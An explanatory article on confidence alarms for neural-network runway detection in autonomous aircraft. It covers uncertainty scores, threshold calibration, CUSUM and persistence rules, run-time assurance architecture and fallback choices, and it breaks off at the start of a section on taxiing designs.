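# Confidence Alarms in Autonomous Flight: Design, Calibration, and False and Missed Alarms

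## What is a confidence alarm on an autonomous aircraft?

A confidence alarm is a warning, or an automatic handover to a backup, triggered when the reported confidence of an aircraft's onboard neural network in its own output is too low. Designers use neural networks for tasks that are hard to reduce to rules, many of them visual, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Such a network is a *learned component*, a part of the aircraft's software whose behaviour comes from training data. Of these uses, researchers have published the most detail on camera-based landing.

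When an aircraft is four kilometres from the runway, its forward-facing camera shows the runway as a pale strip about ten pixels wide. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can work out the aircraft's position from such an image in three stages. First, a neural network finds the runway and draws a box round it. A second network then marks the runway's four corners, using only the part of the image inside the box. The last stage uses no machine learning. The software already holds the true position of each corner on the ground, and it searches for the camera position and angle from which the corners would appear at the four marked pixels.

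*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that marks the runway's corners and predicts how large its error is likely to be for each one. On ordinary images, the predicted error is typically about one pixel. Suppose the designers set the limit at four pixels. If the aircraft flies into haze and the predicted error rises to six, the alarm sounds and the *fallback* begins, in which the crew breaks off the landing and goes around, or another navigation source takes over.

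*Confidence score* is the general term for the number on which the alarm is based. The system computes it in flight to indicate how far to trust an output. A predicted error size serves the same purpose, but a larger value means lower confidence.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) warn that errors above two pixels in locating a runway's corners can put the computed position out by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of flight. In an image 1,024 pixels across with a 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide and six kilometres away covers about 6.7 pixels. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so measuring the runway one pixel too narrow would make the aircraft seem about a kilometre farther away. The software also uses the runway's length, which keeps the real error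 smaller than that but still leaves little room for inaccuracy. An alarm has to catch failures like one that Valentin and colleagues illustrated in 2025, in which the network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close.

### How it differs from a conventional alert

Some existing cockpit alerts compare a measured quantity with a limit. A terrain warning system calls out "SINKRATE" when the aircraft descends too fast and "GLIDESLOPE" when it drops too far below the radio beam that marks the descent path, according to SKYbrary's *Terrain Avoidance and Warning System (TAWS)*. In one such system, according to a manual hosted by ManualsOnline, a deviation of 1.3 dots (a dot is one division on the pilot's glideslope indicator) triggers a quiet "GLIDESLOPE" below 1,000 feet above the ground, and a deviation of more than 2 dots triggers it at full volume below 300 feet.

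A confidence alarm also compares a number with a limit, but the number describes a computation rather than the flight. No instrument on board measures that number independently. The alarm can sound while the aircraft is exactly on its descent path, if glare has hidden one corner of the runway. It can also correctly stay silent while the aircraft sinks well below the path, if the network has marked every corner accurately and the error is in how the aircraft is being flown.

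The two kinds of alert catch different problems. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, observes that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often assume that its estimate of the situation is correct. In the survey's example of an easy case, a monitor keeps a factory robot from hitting anyone by comparing its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Checking four marked corners is harder because it requires reading the image, which is the job the designers gave to the network. If the network's position estimate is wrong, any later check that uses it starts from the same error.

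### Why a learned component needs watching in flight

Aviation normally deals with software errors before take-off. Engineers write down what each part must do, trace each requirement to the code and verify the result. They cannot do this fully for a network that finds runways, because nobody can write a rule about pixels that describes a runway in every light and from every angle, which is usually why the designers chose a network.

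Ferreira and colleagues give three reasons besides the missing specification: people cannot easily trace how a network reached an output, there are too many possible inputs to check, and networks can be overconfident, giving wrong answers with high scores. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) raises similar concerns in its guidance for machine-learning applications, which lists "unintended behaviour" and the limits of human comprehension among the main challenges. The guidance's first aircraft use case is a camera-based landing system.

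The corner-marking network has too many possible inputs to test them all, because each is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 separate values. The safety target for large aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence, takes about three billion hours without a failure. Valentin and colleagues (2026) point out that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, already treats testing as only one part of verification, because tests cannot show the absence of errors. On their test images, the median corner error was 1.9 pixels, which is usually good enough to compute a position. The mean was 4.4 pixels because the network made much larger errors on a minority of difficult images, many with the runway heavily obscured or partly out of frame.

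Designers add a *runtime monitor*, which is software that watches a learned component in operation and can reject its output. The simplest kind to describe is a confidence alarm, which relies on the network's own confidence score. Its obvious weakness is overconfidence, because the score comes from the same network whose output is in doubt. Valentin and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that their network may be highly confident and severely wrong on images unlike the training data, so they add a separate geometric check.

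Designers also narrow the problem by declaring an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which they intend the component to work. For camera-based landing, this might mean a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway's aiming point, a position within four degrees either side of the centreline, clear daylight, and a runway that is fully in view. Other sensors can check several of these conditions without using the image. The component can still produce a bad output inside the domain, so it still needs a monitor.

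Those conditions come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public set of labelled runway images that several research groups use to test their systems. The original version (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) has 14,433 synthetic training images made with Google Earth Studio and 2,315 test images, of which only 103 came from videos of real landings. The newer version by Bougacha and colleagues has about 110,000 synthetic images from five image generators and includes large airports with several runways, but it covers only good weather.

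### The four outcomes

An alarm either sounds or stays silent, and the output it monitors is either acceptable or wrong, which gives four possible combinations. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured all four on 2,212 synthetic LARD images.

| | Output wrong | Output acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | Correct alarm: 4.0% | False alarm: 6.6% |
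| **Alarm silent** | Missed alarm: 16.2% | Correct silence: 73.2% |

The network in this test only had to draw a box around the runway. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, drew a box where there was no runway, or drew a box that shared less than 70% of the total area covered by it and the true box. The monitor checked the values in the network's last layer rather than the plain confidence score. It rejected a detection if those values fell outside the ranges they had taken during correct detections in training.

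The network gave wrong outputs on about 447 images, and the monitor caught about 88 of them. The monitor also rejected about 146 good outputs, so roughly six alarms in ten were false. A *false alarm* may cause a needless go-around, and it lowers *availability*, the share of time the aircraft can use the system. A *missed alarm* leaves the aircraft acting on a wrong position with no warning.

These percentages do not carry over directly to a real approach, because they count single images and a camera system handles dozens of images a second. If false alarms struck 6.6% of images independently, a system running at 30 images a second would raise about two every second, which no crew would tolerate. Neighbouring images look alike, however, so real errors would come in clusters. The percentages also count a box as wrong if it narrowly fails the 70% test, though such a box may be harmless. A missed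 alarm in the full sense means that no alarm sounds when the output is *dangerously* wrong. Someone therefore has to decide how much error a given operation can tolerate before anyone can count outcomes. In navigation, that figure is called the *alert limit*.

### Wrong, unfamiliar or dangerous?

A confidence alarm can warn of at least three different problems: a wrong output, an unfamiliar input, or danger to the aircraft. People often talk about these alarms without distinguishing among the three.

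Toulouse-Blagnac, one of the airports in LARD 2.0, has two parallel runways, 14L and 14R. Suppose air traffic control has cleared an aircraft to land on 14R, but the network marks the corners of 14L, accurate to the pixel. The output is wrong even though the input is familiar. Airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of the images in LARD 2.0, and this image is sharp and sunlit, so nothing in it is likely to lower the confidence score. The mistake is realistic because the image alone does not show which runway the pilot wants. In their 2026 experiments, Valentin and colleagues had to indicate the runway by painting a small coloured square in the corner of each image, red for left and blue for right. Given the wrong colour, a network that had learned its task well would mark the wrong runway.

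Whether the aircraft is in danger depends on things outside the image. Five kilometres out, with a pilot watching, the error requires only a small correction, but at 200 feet, with another aircraft lined up on 14L, it could kill people. The network's output might be equally wrong in both cases, and its confidence equally high.

The network can also give a correct output for an unfamiliar input. For example, unusual light might wash out the colours of the whole scene while the network still marks the right corners. Engineers call an input unlike the data on which they trained the component an *out-of-distribution input*. Such an input can still be within the design domain, which is a list of stated conditions, because an image can satisfy every condition on the list and still look like nothing in the training set.

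Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss some of a network's errors, although a good deal of research on monitors has treated unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this substitution on standard sets of small images, such as cats, trucks and house numbers, but not on aircraft data. Because they knew which images came from outside the training distribution, they could simulate a perfect detector and count the errors it missed. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones.

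The errors that the perfect detector let through were all on familiar images. One network even misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. The perfect detector also rejected correct answers. After a moderate increase in brightness, one network's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected every brightened image would have rejected a correct answer four times in five.

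Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, and that seems the right test for a confidence alarm. But the test doesn't cover how dangerous an error is. A confidence score doesn't show how much height remains, what is on the runway, or whether a pilot is free to take over, so the aircraft needs other sources for that information before it can choose a sensible response.

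## Where does the confidence score come from?

A classifier is a network that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one raw number for each class, which engineers call a *logit*. Logits have no natural scale, so a standard formula called *softmax* converts them into probabilities. With three classes and logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of the first class is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

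and the other two follow the same pattern. Suppose a network that tells runways, taxiways and roads apart produces logits of 4, 2 and 1 for an image. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives 84.4% for runway, 11.4% for taxiway and 4.2% for road. The confidence score is the largest of these, 84.4%, and designers read it as the chance that "runway" is the right answer.

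That reading has two weaknesses. The probabilities must add up to 100% across the listed classes, so even for a picture of a canal, softmax divides the full 100% among runway, taxiway and road. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 3 from each logit in the example gives 1, −1 and −2 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, even though the lower logits represent weaker evidence for every class.

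The *energy score* keeps information that softmax discards. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines it in its simplest form as minus the natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The first set of logits above has an energy of −4.17 and the second −1.17. Higher energy suggests a less familiar image, because ordinary training tends to lower the energy of images like those in the training set. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier of animals and vehicles gave nearly identical softmax scores to a familiar image (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Energy is not a probability, so converting −7.11 into an error rate requires further data.

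### Scores from an object detector

A runway detector has to locate the runway as well as classify it. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses detectors from the YOLO family, which are popular in landing research because they process an image in a single pass. For each candidate box, these detectors produce an *objectness* score between 0 and 1 for the presence of any object, and a probability for each class. The confidence score is the objectness multiplied by the class probability, so an objectness of 0.90 and a runway probability of 0.95 give a confidence of 0.855. If runways are the only class, the confidence score depends mostly on objectness.

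A detector can produce thousands of boxes for one image. The software removes those that overlap a more confident box, then discards any that score below a threshold. Dario and colleagues set theirs at 0.695, which best balanced missed runways against false ones. The software therefore discards a box that scores 0.69, and the rest of the system receives "no runway" when "possible runway" would be more accurate. The designers still have to decide whether a missing box should trigger an alarm.

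The score is also a poor measure of how accurately the box is placed. A box can clearly contain a runway and still cut off one of its corners, which spoils the next stage of the calculation. Zouzou and colleagues consider the score unreliable because it can be too high or too low, so they add a margin around the box using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set the margin's size. Borrowing a better score from classifiers isn't straightforward. Dario and colleagues note that researchers developed most such methods, including energy, for classification and very few for detection.

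### Predicted error size

A predicted error in pixels is more useful than a probability when a network marks the corners of a runway. The 2025 network by Valentin and colleagues outputs 16 numbers, two for each coordinate of the four corners. One is a mean μ, which is the best estimate of the coordinate, and the other is a standard deviation σ, which is the predicted size of the error. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and σ is right, about 68% of the true coordinates lie within one σ of the estimate and about 95% within two.

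The training images come with the true corner positions, but nobody can label them with the right σ. The network learns it indirectly, through the *loss*, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. For one coordinate with true position y, the loss is the *Gaussian negative log-likelihood*:

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ + a constant

The first term penalises overconfidence, because it becomes large when the real error is much bigger than σ. The second penalises unnecessarily high uncertainty, because it grows with σ regardless of the error. Without the constant, the loss works out as follows.

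| Predicted error size (σ) | Loss if the real error is 1 pixel | Loss if the real error is 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.50 | 8.00 |
| 4 pixels | 1.42 | 1.89 |
| 16 pixels | 2.77 | 2.80 |

The loss for a single error is lowest when σ equals the size of that error. The network cannot predict its exact error on a particular image, since an error it could predict exactly could also be corrected. Training therefore moves σ toward the typical error across images that the network represents similarly. A predicted error of six pixels in haze means that the network's errors were about six pixels on similar training images.

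Valentin and colleagues credit the technique to David Nix and Andreas Weigend, who published it in the 1990s. The formula in the 2025 paper lacks a factor of one half on the logarithm. This may be a misprint, but a network trained on it as printed would learn values of σ about 30% too small.

This score takes very little computation. Valentin and colleagues added a single layer for it, and their complete networks process 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Airbus, adds the score to an existing network. They freeze the original network and train extra layers to predict the size of its errors. The corner positions stay the same, which matters if a team has already spent months validating them. The extra layers increase the computation by 4% to 16%.

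Klushyn and colleagues also predict a direction for the error. Their layers describe an ellipse around each corner, which can be long and tilted if the predicted error is smaller across the runway's edge than along it. To get a single score, they add the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) in the two directions and scale the sum to the size of the object. They tested this on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, where the task was to mark people's joints. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of good marks above bad ones, the predicted errors of their smallest model scored 0.935, a modest improvement over the 0.913 of the visibility score already built into the detector. A random order scored 0.791.

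The Gaussian assumption is open to some doubt. Valentin and colleagues justify it on the grounds that camera noise, lighting and other small independent errors tend to add up to a bell curve. That argument doesn't cover a blunder, such as marking the wrong line as the far end of the runway. Klushyn and colleagues found more large errors on the photographs of people than a bell curve would predict. The network often confused left and right legs in those photographs. The bell curve fit much better on runways, probably because their shape varies so little.

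A landing alarm may also need the error in metres. Klushyn and colleagues carry the ellipses through the position calculation to get a region of uncertainty around the aircraft, but they found the region less accurate than the ellipses. The calculation treats small changes in pixels as proportional to changes in position, which is inaccurate when the runway is far away and covers only a few pixels. It also assumes that the camera's lens and mounting are known exactly.

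### Disagreement between networks

Another approach is to get several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ. An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately for the same job, usually from different random starting values. Suppose five networks place a corner at 99.5, 99.8, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.4 pixels from the left of the image. The standard deviation of these answers is about 0.3 pixels. On an image unlike those in the training data, they might place it at 94, 96, 99, 103 and 108 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 5. Engineers expect this because training pushes the networks toward similar answers on familiar images but leaves them free to differ on others. The networks can still agree on a wrong answer, since they all learned from the same data.

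Five networks need about five times the computation of one. If a processor can run one landing network on 30 to 60 images a second, it could run five in turn on only 6 to 12. More processors would restore the speed but add weight and use more power.

*Monte Carlo dropout* produces a similar spread from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on. They run the same image many times with different units switched off, then use the average as the answer and the spread as the uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which tested the method on medical images, found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 runs. Doing 20 runs one after another would slow the landing network to between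 1.5 and 3 images a second.

Designers often choose dropout over an ensemble of several networks to save computing resources. The clear savings are in memory and training, because there is only one network to store and train. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), a proposal for small satellites, uses 20 dropout runs on the grounds that several networks would be impractical on hardware with limited power. Yet 20 runs of one network take more arithmetic than one run each of five networks of the same size. Timings also vary with the implementation. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports that a five-network ensemble took about four times as long as its dropout model.

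Ensembles seem to give better uncertainty estimates than dropout. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that dropout often understates the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used uncertainty estimates to weight a network's errors on recorded data, then measured how well the result correlated with the network's actual driving performance. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.80.

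It may be possible to find disagreement with less computation. *UfM* (2026) compares one network's distance estimates from different viewpoints as a vehicle moves, and it has run on board a miniature self-driving car. The method might also work for an aircraft on approach, which sees the same runway from a series of positions.

### Noisy images and missing training data

These scores respond to different causes of error. One is noise or ambiguity in the data, called *aleatoric* uncertainty. If haze blurs the far end of a runway across five pixels, even a perfect network cannot locate that end exactly, and more training images of the same kind won't help. The other is a lack of suitable training data, called *epistemic* uncertainty. A network that was never trained on snow-covered runways may mark their corners badly even when a pilot could see them clearly, and training on snowy images could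 fix that. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model trained on only one stretch of a sine wave. Outside that stretch its predictions are wrong, and a good score should show growing uncertainty there.

A single probability can hide why a system is uncertain. Suppose two networks classify a distant grey strip as a runway or a road. If both give a 50% probability of a runway, the image is probably too unclear to tell. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, each gives a definite answer, but their training did not determine which is right. The average is 50% either way, so the two cases can be distinguished only by how much the networks disagree.

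| Score | Response to noisy or ambiguous images | Response to lack of training data | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | Good, between the listed classes | Unreliable | 1 |
| Detection score | Partial: presence of a runway, little about its exact position | Unreliable | 1 |
| Energy score | Partial | Its main purpose | 1 |
| Predicted error size | Good, for kinds of noise found in training | Unreliable | 1 |
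| Ensemble disagreement | Weak | Its main purpose | About 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Weak | Its main purpose, but often too low | About 20 |

Engineers can cover both causes by building an ensemble in which every network also predicts its own σ. The total variance is the average of the σ² values plus the variance of the networks' answers. If each network predicts a σ of 1 pixel and their answers have a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the total variance is 1 + 25 = 26, which gives a total σ of about 5.1 pixels. Almost all of this variance comes from disagreement between the networks, which suggests a gap in the training data.

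Recent landing research tends to use scores that need only one run of the network. Valentin and colleagues and Klushyn and colleagues predict error sizes, while Zouzou and colleagues and Dario and colleagues filter boxes by detection score, then apply a separate safeguard. In these papers, softmax, energy, ensembles and dropout appear mainly as earlier work or alternatives. Zouzou and colleagues object to ensembles and dropout because they take computing time and require changes to the model or its training. Avoiding them is reasonable for a system that has to keep up with a moving aircraft, but it favours the scores that are weakest at detecting gaps in the training data. Klushyn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, having found that their predicted errors failed to flag some bad outputs in fog, and make it a priority for future work.

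### Confidence in a whole task

Each score so far applies to one output, such as a box or a corner. Researchers also separately estimate how likely an autonomous system is to complete its task. The two kinds of score can differ. For example, haze might ruin the corner estimates on an approach that the aircraft can complete safely by satellite navigation.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, set out an influential version of this second idea, building on earlier work by the same group at the University of Colorado. They define self-confidence as a system's "perceived ability to achieve assigned goals", allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state and its own reasoning. An older proposal relied on experts to write down in advance where a system was likely to fail. The Colorado group wanted the system to compute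 this for itself, from five factors:

- whether it has interpreted the user's instructions correctly
- whether its model of the world and its data are good enough
- whether its planning method suits the problem
- whether the likely outcomes are acceptable
- how it has performed on similar tasks before

The test case was a simulated ground vehicle escorting an important person through a road network while avoiding a pursuer. In one version of the scoring, the vehicle loses 1 point for every step it takes, loses 1,000 if the pursuer catches it and gains 1,000 if it reaches the exit. The software simulates the plan many times and compares how often the total is above the lowest score the user would accept with how often it is below. A difficult road network can produce low confidence even if every sensor is working.

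The 2018 paper concentrates on the planning method. It compares the scores a planner achieves with those predicted for a trusted reference planner, and gives a rating of 1 if the two match. The rating depends heavily on how much scores vary across all tasks. In a toy example, a planner that fell slightly short of the reference was rated 0.667 when scores varied by 5 points, but 0.002 when they varied by only 0.05. Someone has to choose which tasks to include, so the rating is less objective than the formula makes it look.

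*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is a much longer account of the framework, but it develops only two of the five factors in detail, the likely outcomes and the planning method. Of the other three, the quality of the system's model and data matters most for a network facing conditions missing from its training.

The 2018 version also calculates its score before the task begins, which is too early for an alarm in flight. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a method that updates the score during the task, and tests it on a simulated delivery. A quick statistical test compares what the system observes with what its model predicted, and the software recalculates its confidence when the two diverge. On an approach, a headwind stronger than forecast might trigger a new estimate of whether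 the aircraft can still land safely.

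## How does a falling score become an alarm and a response?

To turn a confidence score into an alarm, designers decide how low the score may fall, how long it must stay low, who or what receives the alert, and what the aircraft does next. These decisions affect one another. For example, waiting longer to confirm a low score may use up the height needed for a go-around.

### Setting the threshold

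Designers usually set the alarm threshold using held-out data, which are labelled images kept out of training. Suppose the score is the predicted error size of a network that marks runway corners. The designers run the network on the held-out images, keep those on which its output was acceptable, and sort them by predicted error. If 10,000 images remain and the target is one false alarm per 1,000 images with acceptable output, they set the threshold so that only ten images have a predicted error above it. Training images are unsuitable because a network tends to be more accurate and more confident on images it has already seen.

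*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) uses ranks instead of raw scores. The researchers set aside 2,040 calibration images and used a separate network to score how unfamiliar each one was. For each new image, the software computes a *p-value*, the fraction of calibration images that are at least as unfamiliar. If 20 of the 2,040 are, the p-value is about 0.01. An alarm that sounds whenever the p-value drops below 0.01 should go off on about 1% of familiar images, whatever units the score has.

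The number of held-out images limits how low the target false-alarm rate can be. With 2,040 images, a target of one in 1,000 depends on the two images with the most extreme scores, and a target of one in 100,000 is not achievable. The rate also holds only while the aircraft meets the same mix of conditions as in the held-out set. A threshold set on clear-weather approaches may produce many more false alarms in light haze, even if the network still marks the corners accurately. The procedure does not control missed alarms, which depend on how well the score separates bad outputs from good ones. A stricter threshold catches more bad outputs but also produces more false alarms.

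### From single frames to a rule over time

An approach from three nautical miles (5,556 metres) at 70 metres a second lasts about 79 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 2,400 frames in that time. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per frame would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms per approach. If the frames were independent, about 91% of good approaches would have at least one false alarm.

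The simplest remedy is a *persistence rule*, which sounds the alarm only after several low-confidence frames in a row. If the frames are independent, the chance that three given consecutive frames are all low is 0.001³, or one in a billion. With 2,400 frames per approach, that comes to about one false alarm in 400,000 approaches.

Real frames are not independent, because the aircraft moves only 2.3 metres between them. Cai and Koutsoukos measured the correlation between scores in a driving simulation that produced 20 images a second. On average, it fell below 0.1 only for images more than nine frames apart, or nearly half a second. In recordings from a real car, at seven images a second, the images had to be more than six frames apart, or close to a second.

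As a rough model, suppose that one frame in 1,000 is still low, but that after each low frame the next is also low 90% of the time. The 2.4 low frames per approach then come in bursts that average ten frames, or about 0.24 bursts per approach. A burst lasts at least three frames 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the rule gives a false alarm on about one approach in five. That is about 80,000 times the rate calculated for independent frames.

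Waiting for a third frame takes only a fifteenth of a second, in which the aircraft travels less than five metres. Waiting out most bursts takes longer. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) studies a drone that taxis itself along a runway. One of its rules ignores heading estimates outside the allowed range if they last less than two seconds. The drone taxis at less than 5 metres a second, so it covers less than ten metres in that time. An aircraft on a standard three-degree approach would cover 140 metres and descend about seven.

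A rule that requires consecutive low-scoring frames can miss a score that flickers between low and normal, because each normal frame resets the count. He and colleagues suggest a second rule for this case, such as allowing no more than three brief lapses in 20 seconds.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, takes account of how bad each frame is as well as how many bad frames there are. The software keeps a running total S and updates it with each new frame:

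Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − δ)

Here xₜ is the warning signal in frame t, such as the predicted error in pixels, and δ is an allowance set a little above the signal's normal level. Ordinary frames lower the total S toward zero, and bad ones raise it. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ, and S is then usually reset to zero.

Suppose the predicted error is normally about one pixel, and the designers choose δ = 2 and τ = 6.

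| Frame | Predicted error (x) | Running total (S) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | No |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | Yes |

A simple alarm for any error above four pixels would have sounded at frame 2, on an isolated blip, and then stayed silent through the steady deterioration from frame 6 onward. CUSUM stays silent at the blip and sounds during the deterioration. It also responds faster to larger errors. Starting from zero, a steady error of six pixels sets it off on the second frame, while a steady error of three pixels takes seven frames. An error that settles at two pixels never sets it off, so δ determines which lasting faults the alarm misses.

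Similar neighbouring frames are still a problem with CUSUM. A harmless patch of glare that lasts a second adds to the total 30 times. Designers need to tune δ and τ on whole recorded approaches, because a shuffled collection of single images doesn't preserve these runs of similar frames.

### Detection delays in the Vanderbilt tests

The best-documented delays come from road driving. In a simulation by Cai and Koutsoukos, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a neural network estimates the distance from camera images. The network's training data covered rain settings from 0 to 20 on a scale that runs to 100. The rain stayed within that range in 108 test episodes and grew heavier in another 92.

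Their alarm measured how unfamiliar the images were instead of using the distance network's own confidence. One version reconstructed each image several times, treated poor reconstructions as a sign of unfamiliarity, and passed the result to CUSUM. Another measured how far each image lay from the centre of the training data, as represented inside a second network, and combined the last 10 to 20 frames without CUSUM. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the parts of the image that most affected the distance estimate.

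| Alarm method | False alarms in 108 familiar episodes | Missed alarms in 92 rainy episodes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with CUSUM | 0–2 | 0 | 0.9–1.0 s |
| Reconstruction with CUSUM, weighted | 0–1 | 0 | 1.1–1.2 s |
| Distance from centre | 0–2 | 0 | 0.6–0.9 s |
| Distance from centre, weighted | 0–2 | 0 | 0.7–0.9 s |

The ranges cover different settings of each method. Without CUSUM, the reconstruction signals for familiar and rainy images overlapped by about 32%, which would have caused many false alarms.

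These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the alarms perform. The researchers searched for settings that gave fewer than two false alarms and an average delay below 25 frames, and they describe no separate set of episodes for tuning. Even with separate data, zero false alarms in 108 episodes would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3% per episode. The delay is also measured from when the rain passes the training limit, when the distance estimates were still accurate. The weighted methods were slower partly because they gave less weight to changes that hardly affected the estimate.

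The team also used recordings from a real car, training on cloudy motorway driving and testing on sunny residential streets. There were no false alarms in 50 familiar episodes, and the average delay was 10 to 16 frames. That is fewer frames than in the simulation, but at seven images a second it amounts to 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. A landing aircraft would travel 100 to 160 metres in that time.

Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports a related test on airport images from Boeing. The detector had learned from images of aircraft and ground vehicles, and images of people served as the unfamiliar class. It rated a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one about 85% of the time. The images were separate frames, so the test does not measure detection delay.

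### Run-time assurance

An alarm is useful only if the aircraft can respond safely. In *run-time assurance*, a simple, trusted system takes over when a complex one misbehaves. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, sets out the design. ASTM's committee wrote it mainly for drones. The aim is to let designers use software, such as a neural network, that they cannot verify by traditional methods.

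Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, explain the thinking behind the current edition, which was still a draft when they wrote. They trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of the late 1990s, in which a plain but reliable controller protects a high-performance one. The standard divides the job among five parts:

- the *complex function*, which nobody has fully verified, such as the landing network
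- an *input manager*, which checks incoming data before the trusted parts use it
- a *safety monitor*, which looks for misbehaviour
- a *switch*, which changes the source of the commands
- one or more *recovery functions*, which keep the aircraft safe after the switch

Engineers must develop every part except the complex function to the level of rigour that the job demands. If a wrong runway position could cause a catastrophe, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the strictest level. The recovery function may perform less well than the network, but it must be safe wherever the network operates. Each operating condition needs a monitor that can detect the failure and a recovery function that can handle it. If either is missing, the designers must add it or prohibit the aircraft from operating in that condition.

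The monitor can check the behaviour of the whole aircraft or check the complex function directly. A confidence alarm checks the function, but it doesn't fit the standard well, because the score is itself unverified data and the trusted parts are not supposed to rely on such data without a check. An input manager could reject a score that is frozen or out of range, but it would have much more trouble catching a wrong score that looks normal.

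Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the scheme to learned components because a network may still behave in ways its designers did not expect, and that behavior should not affect safety. The monitor therefore has to trigger before the aircraft reaches the edge of safe operation, with enough margin for the detection delay, the switch and the recovery.

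### Choosing a fallback

A go-around is a natural response when the camera system fails and nothing else can guide the landing, because it doesn't require an exact runway position. But it needs engine power, a clear path ahead and some height, since the aircraft keeps sinking while the engines gain thrust. Each needless go-around burns fuel, takes time and puts the aircraft back into the traffic pattern.

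The aircraft can continue the landing on a backup sensor if the runway has a radio landing beam or the aircraft's satellite navigation is accurate enough for the approach. The backup must not share the camera's weakness. A second camera, for example, adds little in the same haze. The monitor must also check that the backup is working before switching to it.

ASTM also allows a person to act as the recovery function. Handing over control makes most sense when that person has time to understand the situation. An aircraft five kilometres from the runway reaches it in about 70 seconds, but one at 200 feet on a three-degree path touches down in about 17. A remote supervisor also has to cope with radio delay, and people do not always respond to alarms as designers expect.

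The choice is easier on the ground, where the aircraft can stop. That may be one reason two of the most detailed published designs are for taxiing.

### Two designs for taxiing aircraft

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) worked on a drone with a camera on its wing. A neural network estimates the drone's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller steers. The researchers added a statistical model that estimates the probability that the drone is truly within two metres of the centreline.

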